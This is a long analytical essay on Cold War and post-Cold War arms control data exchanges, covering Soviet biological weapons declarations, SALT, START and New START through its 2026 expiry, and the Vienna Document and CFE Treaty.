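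In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information on their high-containment laboratories and other relevant facilities. The exchange was only politically binding and included no inspections. The Soviet Union took part and claimed that all its work was defensive. In February 1991 President Bush reported to Congress that illegal work was continuing at several Soviet facilities, some of them missing from the Soviet declaration. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, quoted the report that June in a newsletter from UNIDIR (1991). If the report was right, the declaration was false about the purpose of some facilities and incomplete because it omitted others.

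The United States had suspected something of the kind since 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk. Soviet doctors counted 64 deaths and blamed contaminated meat. American officials believed spores had escaped from a military laboratory, and they raised the matter with Moscow regularly from March 1980. But they had no right to visit the city, and by 1991 the Soviet government had still not let outside scientists examine the evidence there.

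People inside the programme provided the answer. In late October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention entered into force, the director of one of the main research institutes defected to Britain. The following spring, the British and American governments asked Moscow to shut the programme down. Senior officials from the two countries, including Bush and Margaret Thatcher, raised it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Leitenberg found Politburo documents showing that Gorbachev knew about it.

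Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme in 1992, under American pressure. Later that year a second senior figure, Ken Alibek, left for the United States. Alibek writes in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of Biopreparat's work. That was nearly three years after the first defection, and 17 years after the Soviet Union had bound itself not to have such a programme.

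Parts of the Soviet biological weapons programme remain unknown. Russia agreed in September 1992 to open its military biological facilities to British and American visitors, but talks on how to do this collapsed in 1996, and the three main military laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that the programme's documents are still secret and that most of the available information comes from former Biopreparat staff. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials again claimed that the work had been purely defensive.

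Inspections would have only partly solved the problem. An inspector can count the warheads on a missile in 15 minutes, but may not be able to tell whether a fermenter is used to grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Still, a right to visit Sverdlovsk in 1979 would have given Western experts better evidence than ten years of letters did. Negotiators later tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen 2002) describes how the dispute then derailed a conference of the convention's members.

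### Are unchecked declarations worth having?

Supporters of declarations can reply that even a false one is useful. A government that makes a specific claim gives its rivals something they may later be able to disprove, and the risk of exposure may discourage it from cheating. Meselson made a version of this argument in 1991, when he wrote that regular declarations would provide a baseline, so that other states could ask precise questions about any departures from it. But he also wanted foreign visitors to be able to enter any part of a declared laboratory, and suggested that countries post scientists to each other's facilities.

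The correspondence about Sverdlovsk gives his argument some support. In August 1988 Moscow told Washington where the military laboratory was, and in December it corrected its answer. In the State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989), a declassified cable, American officials noted the correction, asked for more detail and considered the Soviet reply a "useful basis" for further questions. The Soviets also asked about American laboratories that worked for the Pentagon. But none of this had exposed the programme when the institute director defected five months later.

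The SS-23s seem to offer a stronger case for unchecked declarations. In 1988 the Pentagon's published estimate was that the Soviet Union had more than 75 of these missiles, so Washington learned a great deal even from an incomplete declaration of 239. The declaration also made the later accusation precise. Moscow had declared a figure and announced that it had destroyed the last missile, so it could not easily explain away a battalion of them in East Germany. Moscow confirmed the transfers within weeks of the accusation.

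The difference is largely due to what Moscow had declared. A photograph of one extra missile can disprove a claim to have 239 missiles, or to have none left. But to disprove a claim that a laboratory does only defensive research, a rival needs someone who knows what the work is for, and the Soviet Union was very good at preventing such people from leaving the country.

In both cases the declaration was useful only after the West had found the truth by other means. Exposing the truth did not always fix the problem either, since the biological programme continued for more than two years after the first defection. An unchecked declaration can also do harm if the other side relies on it. Hyde complained that American officials had readily accepted the figure of 200 because they had so little information of their own.

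Soviet leaders seem to have worried more about inspectors than about being caught in a lie. Leitenberg found that by November 1986 the Politburo was discussing whether to destroy its biological stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme, because a planned chemical weapons treaty might bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention had prompted no such discussion. Even with the prospect of inspections, the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989.

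The lack of inspections also hurt the Soviet Union when it was telling the truth. In the early 1980s the United States accused it of supplying toxins for attacks in Southeast Asia, where witnesses described a yellow rain. Meselson reported that American, British and Swedish laboratories had failed to confirm the toxins, and that the yellow samples properly examined under a microscope were full of pollen and appeared to be bee droppings. The United States was still repeating the charge in 1991. The Soviet Union denied it, as it had denied the accident at Sverdlovsk, but had no agreed way to prove that this denial was true.

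## Why did Moscow and Washington begin exchanging strategic data, and why did they stop?

In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete blueprints of their armed forces and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Nikita Khrushchev rejected the plan as a cover for spying. He had more to lose than Eisenhower did, because secrecy hid the weakness of Soviet long-range forces. By the end of the decade Khrushchev was boasting of missiles he barely had, and American officials were forecasting hundreds of them. In September 1961, after the first satellite photographs arrived, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers.

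From then on, Soviet totals were much less of a secret from Washington. Even so, Moscow waited almost 18 years before it declared any.

### SALT I: American figures for Soviet missiles

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. A Soviet participant told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that the delegations spent the earliest meetings adjusting to each other and that the bargaining afterwards was hard. Settling the subject of the talks took a year and a half. According to a history from the PIR Center (2024), a Russian think tank, the two governments agreed in May 1971 to seek a permanent treaty on missile defences along with some restrictions on offensive weapons.

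Soviet negotiators used American figures and names for their own missiles. In a transcript at the National Security Archive, a Soviet diplomat recalls that his side always waited for the Americans to offer a figure, then accepted or adjusted it. Some of the secrecy was meant to keep information from other Soviet officials. In an often-repeated story, General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer at the talks, took an American delegate aside and asked him not to discuss Soviet weapons in such detail in front of the Soviet civilians.

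The two sides could rely on American figures for the interim agreement on offensive weapons they signed in May 1972. It froze the number of land-based missile launchers for five years but did not state the Soviet number, which Washington estimated at 1,618. Satellites can check such a freeze fairly well without a declaration, since any silo begun after the cut-off date is a violation. The agreement also barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites.

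### SALT II: the first Soviet figures

SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, set ceilings that would have required the Soviet Union to give up about 250 missiles and bombers. The Americans therefore wanted both sides to agree on the starting figures. When the Soviet delegation finally handed over its numbers, its head, Vladimir Semenov, said the Americans had just repealed 400 years of Russian history, according to Strobe Talbott, a journalist who chronicled the talks.

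The figures revealed little. The memorandum of 18 June 1979, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, gives one number for each side in each of ten categories of forces and does not name any bases. The United States declared 1,054 ICBM launchers, 550 of them for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The Soviet Union declared 1,398 and 608.

American intelligence already had good estimates of these totals, so Moscow gave up a principle but very little information. The Soviet diplomat in the National Security Archive transcript claims that his side never mentioned a figure for its own nuclear arms. He may be remembering the bargaining fairly, but his claim cannot be literally true of 1979.

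The two sides had promised to update the data when the treaty entered into force, but it never did. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the US Senate refused to ratify the treaty.

### Why Moscow agreed to detailed exchange

The INF Treaty followed in 1987. It was the first treaty to include a full and detailed exchange of data, according to *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, a Russian account from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies. Four years later, START I extended the practice to weapons that both countries intended to keep. There are several competing explanations for the change in Soviet policy.

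Moscow may have shared data because satellites had left it with little to hide, but this explains the totals of 1979 better than the disclosures of 1987. Even from the incomplete Soviet declaration of SS-23s in 1987, Washington obtained information that its satellites had not provided.

Economic pressure gave Soviet leaders a reason to want fewer weapons, but it led them to disclose data only indirectly. A government can cut its forces without telling anyone where the remaining ones are. Moscow wanted a treaty, however, and Washington would not sign one without verification. According to notes taken by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, Mikhail Gorbachev told the Politburo in November 1988 that the country was spending two and a half times as much on its military as the United States, and warned that publishing the spending figures would discredit his foreign policy.

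START I also required more data than SALT I because it limited warheads. SALT I had frozen launchers, which satellites could see. START I attributed a fixed number of warheads to each existing missile type and listed those numbers in its data memorandum, according to the treaty text posted by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor. Without the memorandum, neither side could have worked out whether the other was within the limit. This explains why negotiators needed so much data, but not why Moscow agreed to provide it, since Brezhnev had also wanted limits and had offered far less data.

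Brezhnev had been unwilling to let foreigners check, but in January 1986, less than a year after taking office, Gorbachev publicly accepted on-site inspection as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons. American negotiators had been demanding the right to inspect any suspect site at short notice. As long as Moscow refused inspections, Washington could make this demand without considering the consequences at home. In 1987 the negotiators retreated from it, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right at American weapons plants and intelligence facilities.

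Gorbachev's arrival best explains when the exchanges began, and the new treaty limits best explain how much the two sides disclosed. His reforms alone don't explain the disclosures, because his government was lying about its biological weapons programme in the same years that it gave Washington the coordinates of its missile bases. It disclosed most where a treaty set limits that Moscow wanted and allowed inspectors to check compliance.

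### How the inspections ended

The exchange that Gorbachev began lasted more than three decades, with a gap between START I and New START. By the US State Department's count, the parties to New START had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by February 2023. That is nearly six notifications a day for 12 years. The treaty allowed the two sides a combined 36 inspections a year, or 324 over nine years, so they had used practically all of them when they paused inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic.

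The two countries kept exchanging data and notifications during the pause, and the treaty narrowly avoided expiring. In late 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the first Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused. Two weeks after taking office, Joe Biden agreed with Vladimir Putin to extend the treaty for the full five years it allowed.

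Inspections never resumed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies closed their airspace to Russian aircraft. When Washington proposed restarting inspections that summer, Moscow objected that sanctions and visa problems would keep its own inspectors from travelling on equal terms. On 8 August it declared all its facilities temporarily exempt from inspection, citing a treaty clause for exceptional cases. American officials replied that the sanctions did not prevent Russian inspectors from coming.

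The treaty's joint committee, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, was due to meet in Cairo at the end of November 2022, but Russia called off the meeting at the last moment. On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying with the treaty, because it had refused inspections and refused to meet in the commission. Neither finding concerned the number of Russian weapons.

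Three weeks later, on 21 February, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. In the same speech he accused NATO specialists of helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases with drones, and called it absurd for the West to ask to inspect those bases. His complaint was partly a pretext, since Russia had begun refusing inspections before the first of those attacks. But the war had changed the transparency-security trade-off, because a bomber base that Moscow could open to American inspectors in 2019 was by 2023 a target for a country that the United States was arming.

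The Federation of American Scientists notes that Putin refused to return to the treaty unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. He also wanted future talks to cover British and French weapons.

### What stopped and what continued

New START had a procedure for withdrawal but none for suspension, and Washington called Russia's suspension legally invalid. It responded in stages with what it called countermeasures, which international law permits when the other side has broken an agreement first. Washington said it would reverse them if Russia returned to compliance.

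| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Refused them from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023 |
| Six-monthly database | Stopped in February 2023 | Withheld it from March 2023 |
| Notifications about treaty weapons | Stopped in February 2023 | Stopped most in June 2023 |
| Telemetry from flight tests | Stopped in February 2023 | Stopped in June 2023 |
| Notices of missile launches | Continued | Continued |
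| Limits on weapons | Promised to keep to them | Kept to them |

In May 2023 the United States published its totals for 1 March, including 1,419 deployed warheads, and urged Russia to do the same, but Russia did not. Russia's last declared total, for September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the limit.

The launch notices survived New START's expiry because they come under a separate agreement. The American and Soviet foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 31 May 1988, more than three years before START I. Each side must tell the other at least 24 hours before it launches an ICBM or a submarine-launched missile, and give the planned date and the launch and landing areas. A notice remains valid for four days, so a short delay needs no new message.

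The 1988 agreement protects both sides from mistaking a test for an attack, and it requires them to reveal very little. For a launch at sea, a country need only name the body of water or the quarter of the ocean that the submarine will fire from, which would not help anyone find it. Each notice also covers a single launch that satellites and radars would detect within minutes, so the sender mainly reveals when the launch will happen.

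Moscow has even gone beyond the 1988 agreement, which does not cover intermediate-range missiles. In November 2024 it sent Washington an automatic warning about half an hour before firing a new missile of that range, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia had stopped reporting where its missiles were stationed, but it still did not want American officers to misread one in flight.

### The offer before the deadline

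In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered. Around the time the treaty expired, American and Russian officials in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement, and the Kremlin confirmed the talks. Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, later said he knew of no such agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

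The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, three years after the data exchange had stopped. Putin's offer would have given the United States a Russian promise about warhead numbers, but it would not have revived the exchange or provided a new way to check that promise.

### Did the treaty still serve American interests?

The Trump administration argued that a treaty with Russia alone was out of date. In a speech in Geneva the day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said a new agreement would have to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and deal with China's rapid build-up. He called Russia's lead in shorter-range weapons, which New START did not cover, an "intolerable disadvantage".

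The argument has some merit. The two governments set New START's limits in 2010, when China had a few hundred warheads and American planners treated Russia as their only nuclear rival of comparable size. By 2024 the Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile at more than 600 warheads and expected it to pass 1,000 by 2030. If the United States has to deter both countries at once, a limit based on Russia's forces may be too low. The concern was bipartisan. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, an adviser to Biden, said that the United States might need to deploy more weapons in the coming years if its rivals continued on their course.

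Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators on New START, drew the opposite conclusion from the same Chinese build-up, which she thought made limits on Russia more useful. Testifying to the Senate two days before the treaty expired, she warned that Russia could quickly load extra warheads onto its missiles, and that the United States would be worse off if it had to deal with that and China at once.

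The argument about China is also much stronger against the limits than against the data exchange. A larger Chinese arsenal might be a reason to raise the limit of 1,550 warheads, but it gives the United States no reason to want less data on Russia's missiles, and letting the treaty expire produced no Chinese data. In 2023, some Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee raised an objection that applied to both the limits and the exchange. They argued that Russia could not be trusted and that an agreement nobody could enforce only undermined American security.

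### Why China stayed out

The first Trump administration tried to bring China into nuclear talks in 2020 and failed. China has since said that Washington and Moscow must first make large cuts in their arsenals. On the day New START expired, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said again that China would not join disarmament negotiations for the time being.

Chinese officials talk mostly about the size of the arsenals, but disclosure would also be riskier for China than for the larger nuclear powers. A country with thousands of warheads can reveal where its silos are and still expect enough weapons to survive an attack. A smaller force depends more on an enemy not knowing how many missiles it has or where they are. The Soviet Union had roughly the same reason for secrecy in the 1950s, and China's reason becomes weaker as its arsenal grows.

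Political disputes have also hindered talks with China. Chinese and American officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. It has accepted narrower exchanges. China and Russia signed a launch notification agreement in 2009 and extended it in 2020, and in September 2024 Beijing gave Washington advance notice of an ICBM test over the Pacific. Like the American and Russian notices, these messages reduced the risk of a false alarm but disclosed very little about nuclear forces.

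### Since February 2026

Both former parties to New START at first signalled restraint. On 11 February Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament that Russia would respect the expired limits as long as the United States did. DiNanno said that Washington might enlarge its forces if the president ordered it. Congress had already set aside $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the Navy had disabled to comply with the treaty.

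Moscow and Washington did not begin talks. In June, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Moscow had noticed some American interest in discussing strategic issues, but that American policy towards Russia would have to change first (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Рябков*, 2026). In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed Washington for the treaty's end (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). By August, six months after the treaty expired, a source told the newspaper Kommersant that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

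The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was more encouraging. In September he said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). But in October Ryabkov again saw no basis for resuming a dialogue with Washington, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). The two men were probably describing the same policy. Russia wants nuclear talks, but as part of a wider settlement with the United States. Since 2023 Ryabkov has rejected compartmentalisation, the Cold War practice of negotiating on nuclear weapons separately from other disputes.

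Washington wanted a wider group of countries instead. On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO said that a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). The Shenzhen summit followed three days later. Xinhua's text of the declaration, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers nuclear weapons in two sentences at the end, after points on the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The Korea Times reported that Putin acknowledged the declaration set no ambitious goals.

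In one small sign of movement, a statement by Xi Jinping before the meeting did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. But Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they halted their build-up, which suggests that they were still making the demand in private (both remarks were reported by the Arms Control Association). Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that, the day after the summit, Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, although the meeting might bring them closer.

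Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, was unimpressed. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he pointed out that China, Russia and the United States had already been discussing nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on arms control. He wanted all five to freeze their long-range forces and add no warheads to existing missiles. Without inspections, it would be very hard to check that no warheads had been added.

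### What each side can no longer see

The United States and Russia can still photograph each other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but they cannot easily see how many warheads each missile carries. Both forces could grow fastest by adding warheads to existing missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs and another 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could at most double the 400 warheads on its ICBMs, and could realistically add 400 to 500 to its submarines. The American work would take months for the submarines and longer for the ICBMs.

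The Federation expects planners on both sides to assume the worst when they lack data, which could lead each side to add weapons because it fears the other is doing so. Critics of the treaty can fairly reply that the United States lost no information when it expired, since Russia had stopped sending any in 2023.

Since then, American intelligence has still been able to estimate Russia's warhead numbers without inspections. The State Department's 2024 compliance report judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it slightly at times. Such estimates are much less certain than an inspector's count, and the uncertainty is likely to grow as the last declared figures go out of date.

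One of the Federation's analysts and Igor Morić of Princeton have worked on a substitute they call "Cooperative Technical Means". Each side would agree to let the other use satellites to count its missile launchers and track the number and location of its heavy bombers. No inspectors would have to cross a border, which makes the idea more realistic while the war in Ukraine continues. The arrangement could replace much of the old database, but satellites would still have trouble counting the warheads inside a missile's nose cone.

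## How did Europe's exchange on conventional forces work, and what became of it?

An army brigade is harder to keep track of than a missile silo because it has hundreds of vehicles and can drive to another country. Under the Vienna Document, states therefore report each unit as it should be in peacetime, at its home base. This keeps the exchange simple enough for 57 states with very different armies, but it made the reports of little help in 2021, when Russian brigades left their home bases and gathered near Ukraine.

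### What each state reports in December

Under the current version, the Vienna Document 2011, each state must send a report to all the others by 15 December, with figures valid on the following 1 January. The report sets out the chain of command of the state's air forces down to the wing, and of its land forces down to the brigade or regiment. For each land combat unit at that level, it gives the location, the authorised number of personnel and the number of major weapons by type.

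An entry for a mechanised brigade would look roughly like the one below. The brigade and its figures are invented.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | 12th Mechanised Brigade |
| Subordinate to | 3rd Division |
| Status | Active |
| Headquarters | Karsholm Barracks, with coordinates |
| Authorised peacetime strength | 4,200 |
| Battle tanks | 44 Leopard 2A4 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 88 CV9030 |
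| Armoured personnel carriers | 60 M113 |
| Anti-tank missile launchers on armoured vehicles | 12 |
| Artillery and mortars of 100 mm or more | 18 M109 howitzers, 12 mortars |
| Armoured bridge-layers | 3 |
| Attack helicopters | None |

The personnel figure is the number of posts, so a neighbour cannot learn from it how many of the 4,200 soldiers are present or whether they are ready to fight.

In the same month, each state reports the major weapons it plans to bring into service the following year and whether they will add to older ones or replace them. If the invented brigade were due to receive 18 new howitzers, neighbouring states would learn whether it was doubling its howitzers or only modernising them. A state must also report any plan to enlarge an active combat unit by more than 1,500 troops for more than 21 days.

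Each state sends its defence plans and budgets on a separate timetable, within three months of approving its military budget. They cover its defence policy, the intended size and structure of its forces, and its expected spending over the next few years.

The exchange covers forces in Europe and the former Soviet republics of Central Asia. Russia reports only its forces west of the Ural Mountains. The United States and Canada report the forces they keep in Europe but not those at home. The exchange excludes warships, nuclear missiles and internal security troops, and the only naval forces it covers are amphibious units and land-based aircraft.

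### Evaluation visits and inspections

On an evaluation visit, a small foreign team goes to a unit's home base and compares what it finds with the December entry. Each state must accept one visit a year for every 60 units it reports, rounded up, to a maximum of 15 visits. A state with 150 units must therefore accept three.

That is a very small sample. Suppose a state reports 120 units and 12 of the entries are false. It has to accept two visits, and visitors who choose at random and always recognise a false entry have about a 19 percent chance of finding one. As a side effect of the formula, an army that merges its units into fewer, larger ones receives fewer visits.

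Inspections cover an area instead of a unit. Up to four inspectors spend as much as 48 hours looking for military activity that the host should have announced. No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, and this limit is the same for Luxembourg as for Russia, which has about four million square kilometres in Europe. The OSCE notes that some sensitive areas are closed to inspectors.

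### The CFE Treaty

In the late 1980s, diplomats in Vienna agreed to hold two sets of talks. One included every state in what later became the OSCE and produced the Vienna Document. The other, between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, led to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990.

The two alliances had already spent 16 years negotiating over their armies in Central Europe. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced*, those earlier talks failed because Moscow rejected Western estimates of Soviet strength. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the Western figures for heavy weapons, and the CFE negotiators finished within two years.

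The treaty set equal limits on the equipment each alliance could hold between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*, a chapter from an American history of the treaty, compares these limits with what each side declared at signing. NATO's figures include the equipment of the former East German army.

| | NATO | Warsaw Pact | Limit for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
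| Tanks | 25,091 | 33,191 | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 34,453 | 42,949 | 30,000 |
| Artillery | 20,620 | 26,953 | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 5,939 | 8,372 | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 1,736 | 1,701 | 2,000 |

The eastern states had to give up 34,665 pieces of equipment. NATO set its own ceilings a little below the treaty's and had to give up 12,914.

The exchange on conventional forces had to be fuller than the Vienna Document's because it supported legal limits. A tank in a depot counts towards a limit just as much as one in a brigade, so listing active units was not enough. The *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required each state to report independent battalions, storage sites, repair units and training schools, with their coordinates. States also had to report tanks held by internal security forces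 and sites with more than 15 armoured vehicles or guns awaiting export.

CFE data also stayed current longer. If a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10 percent or more, its government had five days to report the new figure. Governments had to announce permanent changes in the organisation of their forces 42 days in advance.

The declarations also determined how many inspections a state had to accept, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty*. During the first 120 days, the number was equal to 20 percent of the state's "objects of verification", which were mostly units holding treaty weapons. A state that declared fewer such units would therefore face fewer inspections.

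### The Soviet tanks that left the zone

The states exchanged their first data in Vienna's Hofburg Palace on 18 November 1990, the day before they signed the treaty. Delegates stacked books of figures on long tables, then walked round to collect everyone else's. An American negotiator compared the scene to a bazaar, according to the history posted by the Federation of American Scientists. Within days, several governments suspected that the Soviet figures were far too low.

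In July 1988 the Soviet Union had 41,580 tanks in the treaty zone, but it now declared 20,694. Its artillery had fallen from 42,400 pieces to 13,828, and its armoured vehicles from 57,800 to 29,348. American officials told President Bush that the discrepancy was between 20,000 and 40,000 items.

The Soviet explanation turned out to be largely true. The army had moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply, and had destroyed, exported or converted others. The move was legal, since nobody had yet signed the treaty. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had also disclosed the figures to Washington in a letter on 13 October. In January 1991 American intelligence reduced its estimate of the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000 items, according to the Federation of American Scientists history.

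The declaration was therefore much closer to complete than it first appeared. It was still not very reassuring, because the Soviet Union owned most of the missing weapons and could have brought them back.

A smaller group of weapons caused a more serious quarrel because they were still inside the zone. The Soviet command had reassigned three army divisions to the navy and set up new coastal defence forces. It then argued that the treaty did not cover naval units, which together had 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. It also excluded about 1,700 armoured vehicles belonging to its nuclear missile forces. If tanks assigned to the navy did not count, any state could meet its limits by reorganising its forces instead of reducing them.

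The reorganisation also affected inspections. The Soviet Union declared fewer than 1,000 objects of verification, although one of its ambassadors had told other delegations in October to expect 1,600. Because the inspection quota for the first four months was 20 percent of the declared objects, the lower figure meant at least 120 fewer inspections in that period.

In December, James Woolsey, the American negotiator, flew to Moscow, where the Soviet defence minister refused to change the naval figures. Woolsey replied that the United States would accept them "over my dead body". The Soviet Union kept its position when it submitted corrected data on 14 February 1991, and Washington then announced that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet interpretation.

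Gorbachev sent his chief of staff to Washington in May with a compromise, and the signatories accepted it on 14 June. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an American legal commentary, explains how the compromise let both governments keep their interpretations of the treaty. The Soviet Union made a separate, legally binding promise to cap the equipment in its naval units and to cut an equal amount elsewhere. Half of the cuts had to take place inside the zone. Half of 933 tanks was 466.5, and Soviet negotiators, who called it "absurd" to destroy half a tank, agreed to 467.

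The Soviet Union could make some of these cuts by modifying vehicles instead of destroying them. It could remove the seats along one side of 753 armoured vehicles and weld in ammunition racks. The vehicles then carried fewer soldiers and no longer counted toward the limits.

Moscow also made a political promise to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons east of the Urals by the end of 1995, and to leave enough evidence visible by satellite. Foreign inspectors had no right to visit. Russia, which inherited the promise, told the other states six weeks before the deadline that it could not afford to keep it. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, a Russian general said the weapons were no threat because weather and neglect had ruined them. In 1996 the other states accepted a new deadline of 2000 and an offer to let experts examine the equipment.

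Moscow gave way within seven months inside the zone, where the promise was legally binding and the United States had refused to ratify. The political promise took much longer to carry out, and the other states had to rely mainly on satellite pictures and Russian documents to check it.

### How the CFE Treaty ended

The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty entered into force, and eight new states had to divide its weapons and its obligations. The reductions they declared in December 1992 fell 1,789 tanks short of the Soviet Union's obligation. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war, accepted no obligation to cut and wanted tanks lost in battle to count as reductions, which the treaty did not allow.

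Russia objected mainly to the limits on the flanks, the northern and southern edges of the zone, where the treaty let it keep only about a tenth of its total allowance in active units. Moscow had accepted this in 1990, when the southern flank was well inside Soviet territory. After 1991 that flank was Russia's border with an unstable Caucasus, and by 1993 the defence minister was demanding changes. The other parties relaxed the flank limits in 1996.

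In 1999 the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the limits for each alliance with limits for each country. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia regarded ratification and the withdrawals as separate matters, and objected that the old treaty still counted NATO's new eastern members in the former Warsaw Pact's group. In December 2007 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data and accepting inspections. NATO members kept sending their data to Moscow until November 2011.

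Russia left the treaty's consultative group in March 2015 and withdrew from the treaty on 7 November 2023, citing NATO's enlargement. NATO's members then suspended their own participation. The formal withdrawal changed very little, since Russia had not sent a CFE declaration for almost 16 years.

The loss of the CFE Treaty's data exchange left states more dependent on the Vienna Document than they had intended. *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* (von Arx, 2012) described the document as one of several arrangements that reinforced each other, along with the CFE Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. The United States left Open Skies in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

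### Exercises that escaped the rules

The Vienna Document also requires states to give 42 days' notice of an exercise involving at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces. They must invite foreign observers if the number of troops reaches 13,000.

For the Zapad exercise in September 2017, Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops, just too few to require observers. Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, put the number at more than 100,000. Part of the gap came from how the two sides counted. The thresholds apply to troops who exercise together under a single command, so a government can hold simultaneous exercises under different commands and count each separately. Western governments counted all the activity under way at the time.

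Russia's Vostok exercise of 2018 involved about 300,000 troops by Moscow's account, but most of it took place east of the Urals, outside the zone. Snap exercises are exempt from the 42-day notice requirement because the troops themselves get no warning. In February 2014 Vladimir Putin ordered one involving about 150,000 troops, just before Russia seized Crimea.

A government could do most of this while keeping to the text, so the obvious remedy was to change the text. The German Federal Foreign Office says Russia has blocked the five-yearly update since 2016. In 2019 Germany and 33 other states proposed a package that would have lowered the thresholds and allowed more visits, but Russia rejected it. Russia argued that states should carry out the existing document and that it made no sense to offer NATO more openness while NATO was building up forces near Russia's borders.

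### Asking for an explanation

The Vienna Document has a procedure for troop movements that the annual exchange does not explain. A state worried about unusual military activity can question the state conducting it, which has 48 hours to reply. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first state can call a meeting with either that government or all 57 participating states.

The document's checks produced some results in the first year of the war in Ukraine. By October 2014, 27 states had carried out 19 inspections or visits in Ukraine and 11 states had carried out five in Russia, according to Wikipedia's *Vienna Document*. But inspectors could not work in areas the Ukrainian government did not control. In April 2014 separatists in Sloviansk seized a German-led inspection team and held most of its members for eight days.

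In April 2021, as Russian troops gathered near the border, Ukraine asked Russia for an explanation. Russia answered that it was not obliged to give one. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* reports that many states tried this procedure for requesting explanations that month and again in December. Ukraine used it again in February 2022. Russia did not reply in time or attend the meeting that Ukraine then called, and it invaded on 24 February.

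By then the other states could not send inspectors either. In January 2022 Russia had stopped accepting inspections and visits, citing the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Who still sends data

On 16 January 2023 Konstantin Gavrilov, then head of the Russian delegation, wrote to the chair of the OSCE's military forum that Russia would not supply data on its forces for that year. The letter came five weeks before Putin suspended New START. According to the Armenian news site Mamul.am, which drew on Russian and Ukrainian media, Gavrilov's reasons were that the Czech Republic had suspended its obligations towards Russia and that Ukraine had said it would not take part in the exchange. He also complained that Bulgaria, France and Poland had not invited Russia to visit bases, and that the Netherlands had stopped sending Russia its messages.

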